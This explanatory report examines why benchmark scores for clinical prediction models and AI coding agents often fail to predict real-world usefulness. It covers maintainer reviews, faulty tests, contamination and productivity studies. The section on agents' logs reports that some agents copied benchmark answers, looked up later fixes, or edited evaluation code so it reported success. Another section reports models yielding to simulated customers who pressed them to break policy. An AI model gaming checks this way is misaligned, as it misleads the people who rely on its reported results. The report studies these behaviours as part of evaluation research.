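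Reviews of other conditions report mixed results. For models that predict how knee arthritis will progress, *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) gives a median AUC of 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), on a type of facial nerve pain, found no significant difference between internal and external results, but only two of its studies had tested models externally. In both reviews, the internal and external results come from different sets of models, so the gaps may partly reflect which models researchers chose to test externally.

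### Why each site has to test for itself

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can declare a prediction model valid once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They cite a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Based on the spread of results, the researchers estimated that the model's AUC at a new hospital would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87, and that actual deaths would probably be between 23% and 189% of the number predicted. Even after all these tests, a new hospital couldn't know whether the predicted risks would be far too high or much too low.

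Results can also change within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model detected COVID-19 on X-rays with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The two sets overlapped in time, so the passage of time may not fully explain the drop.

Some researchers conclude that external validation is the wrong test. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) proposes recurring tests at each hospital instead, as *All models are local* had done. A hospital that follows this advice starts from the target, as Reiss recommends, but results from other hospitals can still help it decide which models to test. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) takes a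 sensible middle position. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can test it on its own later patients, then run it without showing staff the scores, before anyone relies on it. Tests at other institutions become important when the model is meant for use elsewhere.

If a local test shows poor calibration, the hospital can often repair it without building a new model. The simplest repair multiplies everyone's odds by the same number:

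$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=c\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

For EuroSCORE in 2011, $c$ would be roughly 0.35, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients by risk, so the AUC stays the same. It therefore couldn't have fixed the first Epic model, whose main problem was that it ranked patients badly.

Recalibration can also go wrong when a model leads doctors to treat patients effectively. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 20% risk of dying, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Ten patients die instead of 20, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital lowers the model's predictions, similar patients may fall below the threshold for treatment next year and not get it. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult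 problem, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

The practical objection to local testing is that many sites are too small for it. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients with the disease (or without it, if that group is smaller). MetroHealth recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in about a year, so it could collect that many in three to six weeks, and software can identify the cases from its records.

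The sample that Brant and colleagues used from Indian eye clinics contained about three severe cases per site, collected over more than four years. If the system caught all three at a clinic, its sensitivity there could still be as low as about 30%. Finding 100 severe cases at each of the 45 sites would take around 120,000 gradable images. Brant and colleagues had three specialists grade each image, and they already call monitoring costly.

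Small clinics can share the work by pooling results from sites with the same camera and similar patients, although the average could then hide a problem at one clinic. They can also track figures that don't require a specialist, such as the share of photographs the system rejects or the number of patients it refers each week. A sudden rise in rejections might reveal a broken lamp or an untrained nurse within days. Someone still has to grade a sample of the accepted photographs, because the rejection rate doesn't show whether the system has begun to miss disease in them.

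## Reviews and records of AI work in software and other jobs

SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real open-source project, one of the maintainers, who look after the code, must also read the change and agree to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often AI-written changes (patches) that pass the tests would also satisfy a maintainer.

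### What maintainers would merge

METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 patches that GPT-5 and four Claude models had written for the benchmark's tasks. It didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they would in their own projects.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the corrected rate would be 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

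After this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a margin of about 5 points. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap would have been 35 points.

The correction assumes that inconsistent reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to $(34-10)/(68-10)$, or 41%, instead of 50%. But the projects already contained the human patches, so the maintainers may have recognized some and approved them more readily. In that case 68% is too high a standard and the corrected rates are too low, but nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

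Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because they found many of the additional passing patches badly written.

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, here the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

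| Model | Judged by automatic tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests but ties for last when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, they suggest that changing the grader can change the ranking as well as the scores. METR found only weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rates were also rising more slowly than the test scores.

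METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The results therefore apply to agents whose first draft is final. A company whose engineers send drafts back needs to know how many rounds a patch takes and how much reviewer time each round uses. This review time could help explain why developers in METR's first randomized trial worked more slowly with AI even though models did well on the benchmark.

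### Faults in the tests

OpenAI had different reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI reports that 35.5% of these tasks had tests that required details missing from the description. In one, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features beyond those in the description. For instance, one description covers a single bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

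OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software, and the tests required that detail. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. This shows that the models had seen those tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

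Faulty tests and leaked answers distort the measurement of how well a model does the benchmark's own tasks. This is separate from whether that ability transfers to real use. METR's maintainers tested transfer by judging whether a project would want the code that passes. Even if OpenAI repaired every test and removed every leaked task, maintainers might still reject half of the passing patches. The gap between passing and being accepted could even grow, since more patches that work but are badly written would then pass. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development, but it examined the benchmark and did not measure anyone's development work.

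METR's study can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit, although their results appear to conflict. METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. With a sample this small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as about 19%. Most of the models were also weaker than GPT-5.2, so more of their failures would have been ordinary mistakes. As models improve and solve nearly all the sound tasks, faulty tests will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

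OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review put the share at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%.

The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. On others, a model might guess or remember the hidden requirement. A buyer therefore can't correct the score by assuming that models fail every broken task.

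Outsiders could calculate a score for the sound tasks alone if they knew which ones those were, but OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. That would make scores easier to trust as measurements, but someone would still have to ask maintainers whether they wanted the code.

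### What agents' logs show

A log records the instructions an agent received, the steps it took and how the grader judged the result. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from organizations that test AI systems. Some agents had succeeded by taking shortcuts. Agents doing web research found the benchmark's answers in a public dataset and copied them. On SWE-bench, some looked up the project's later fix in its version history. Others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

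Researchers can also use logs to find out why capable agents fail. They raised scores on one cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Another benchmark's grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which lowered the measured accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Many tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In one set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept improving as the limit rose, up to 50 million tokens.

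Whether a token limit makes a score misleading depends on how the buyer will use the agent. A company that can pay for more tokens should expect better results than the benchmark shows, but one with the same limit should not. The same is true of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software, which lower scores on web-browsing tests. If a customer's agent will face the same puzzles at work, the low score predicts its performance better than a score from a test without them, which would be too high.

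Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline version of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and must follow the airline's policy. The score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. This is a strict measure, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all five only 33% of the time. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an expected answer that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40%.

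Most of that increase follows from the arithmetic of dropping tasks that agents nearly always failed. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks:

$$\frac{1.6+40.0}{2}=20.8$$

The search for faults also began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and its automated part covered only failed attempts, so it could find graders that wrongly rejected good work but would have missed those that wrongly accepted bad work. The corrected score may therefore be too high. Reassuringly, a separate review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which this search had also flagged.

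In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by granting a refund. The logs show that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores. An airline would want to know this, because real customers will keep pushing if it gets them refunds. But 13 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and a simulated customer may push less cleverly than a real one.

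### Programmers' output

Companies that already use AI have records of what their programmers produce. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured as code changes merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month.

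A simple comparison of AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because the early adopters had already been far more productive before they had the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for trends among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their basic equation is

$$\log(y_{it})=\alpha_i+\beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it}+\beta_2\,\text{Post}_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

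$y_{it}$ is the number of changes that developer $i$ wrote in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers. $\text{Adopted}$ is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and $\text{Post}$ is 1 in months after the order to double output. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how a developer's output differs between months with and without AI.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew with use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Code changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer code, with hardly any in the company's oldest projects. A benchmark score, or a pilot on a new project, could therefore make a company with mostly old code too optimistic about AI.

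With the extra output, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed the same, as did the rate of later repairs. But if the share stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals also doubles. A steady rate is also weaker evidence of quality when fewer people are reading the code closely. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, and a hurried reviewer might have approved many of the rejected ones.

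The developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't determine the exact size of its effect. For example, a developer might have adopted it as a busy project began. The company also paid for unlimited use, and its engineers knew which metric management was tracking. He and colleagues therefore treat the gain as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

Three new Claude models came out during the study, and two of them, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, looked like large advances in coding, partly because of their benchmark results. The gain from using AI was not clearly larger after any of the three releases. This comparison comes close to testing whether benchmark gains show up at work, but the company's records don't show which model each developer used. The staff also took up new tools gradually, so better models may have raised output without a visible jump at the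 release date.

The measured effect of AI can depend more on what is counted than on which model is used. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If both percentages applied to the same developers, each release would take about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. The extra code might be waiting for review, going into larger releases, or making small changes that users never notice.

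These studies measure what people produce when they use AI, but not how well benchmark scores predict that output. To test that, researchers would need to compare several models' scores with what similar developers produce using each model. A company could collect this data by randomly assigning models to its teams.

### Professional tasks

Another approach is to give models the work that an organization's staff already do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this in the Epoch Automation Reports with its own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In an informal attempt by one of its researchers in February 2026, the AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average.

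The models met 65% of the marking criteria, which doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may need only new chart labels, or it may be useless because it rests on the wrong data. Employers mainly need to know how long a person would take to bring the work up to standard.

Newer models had come out by November, so Epoch tested six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. The best benchmark results available therefore didn't guarantee acceptable work at Epoch. Epoch tested the models in the setting where it would use them, as Reiss recommends. The test is just another benchmark for a bank or a hospital, though perhaps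 a more realistic one than most.

The overall score on a test that covers several professions depends on how much each one counts. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the overall ranking could easily mislead a software company. With an average of only about 19 tasks per field, a score near 50% in one field has a margin of error of about 22 points.

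Most benchmarks use tasks with answers that software can check, which may make models look better than they are at other work. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is harder for a task such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Easily checked tasks are therefore more likely to appear in both benchmarks and training. Reweighting a benchmark's tasks can't correct for this if none of them are hard to check.

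METR's latest update includes both checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A manager who looked only at results on checkable tasks might therefore expect too much of models when using them to plan research.

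### Twenty-eight cases of failure

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on some measure but disappointed in use. They say the cases show that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic rather than anecdotal. They don't explain how they searched for cases or decided which to include, and they give the total as 28, 25 or 24 in different places.

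The paper is about generative AI, but many of the cases involve other technology, such as heart-monitor alarms and a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. At least one case is a prediction rather than an observed failure. Mondal and Bhardwaj infer that AI summaries plausibly harm memory, because psychologists have shown that people remember more when they have to recall material themselves. They also write in their table that the Epic sepsis model did reasonably well in external tests, although they correctly report in the main text that it missed 67% of cases.

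A more careful selection of failures still couldn't show how often AI fails. In the invented record of 20 systems that a trade association's members had adopted, 17 scored above 80, of which nine failed in use and eight succeeded. In a review of those nine failures alone, every high-scoring system would have failed, but the failure rate among all high scorers was $9/17$, or 53%. With 800 successes instead of eight, the rate would have been $9/809$, or about 1%, and the nine case reports would have been the same.

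The cases are useful for showing how a good score can mislead. One hospital algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so the algorithm understated how much care Black patients needed. In other cases, students or programmers did well with AI help, but this didn't show that they had learned to do the work themselves. Someone planning a pilot could use these cases to decide what to check.

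Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring a system's usefulness by how much it changes what a person can do:

$$U=C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}$$

$C$ stands for a set of measures, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember. $C_{\text{before}}$ can be the person's ability before they first used the system, or their ability without its help at the same later date. With the first choice, changes from other causes are also attributed to the system. A junior engineer would probably improve over six months anyway, so researchers would need a comparison group, like the one He and colleagues used. Mondal and Bhardwaj give values of $U$ only for an invented coding assistant, which helps senior engineers and harms junior ones. For a real system, the Epic sepsis model, they list the comparisons researchers would need to make but don't calculate $U$.

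To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list every adopter in some group at the time of purchase and follow all of them, including those that never publish anything. They would also have to define failure in advance. The software company that He and colleagues studied would count as a success if judged by merged changes, but perhaps as a failure if judged by how carefully people reviewed the code.
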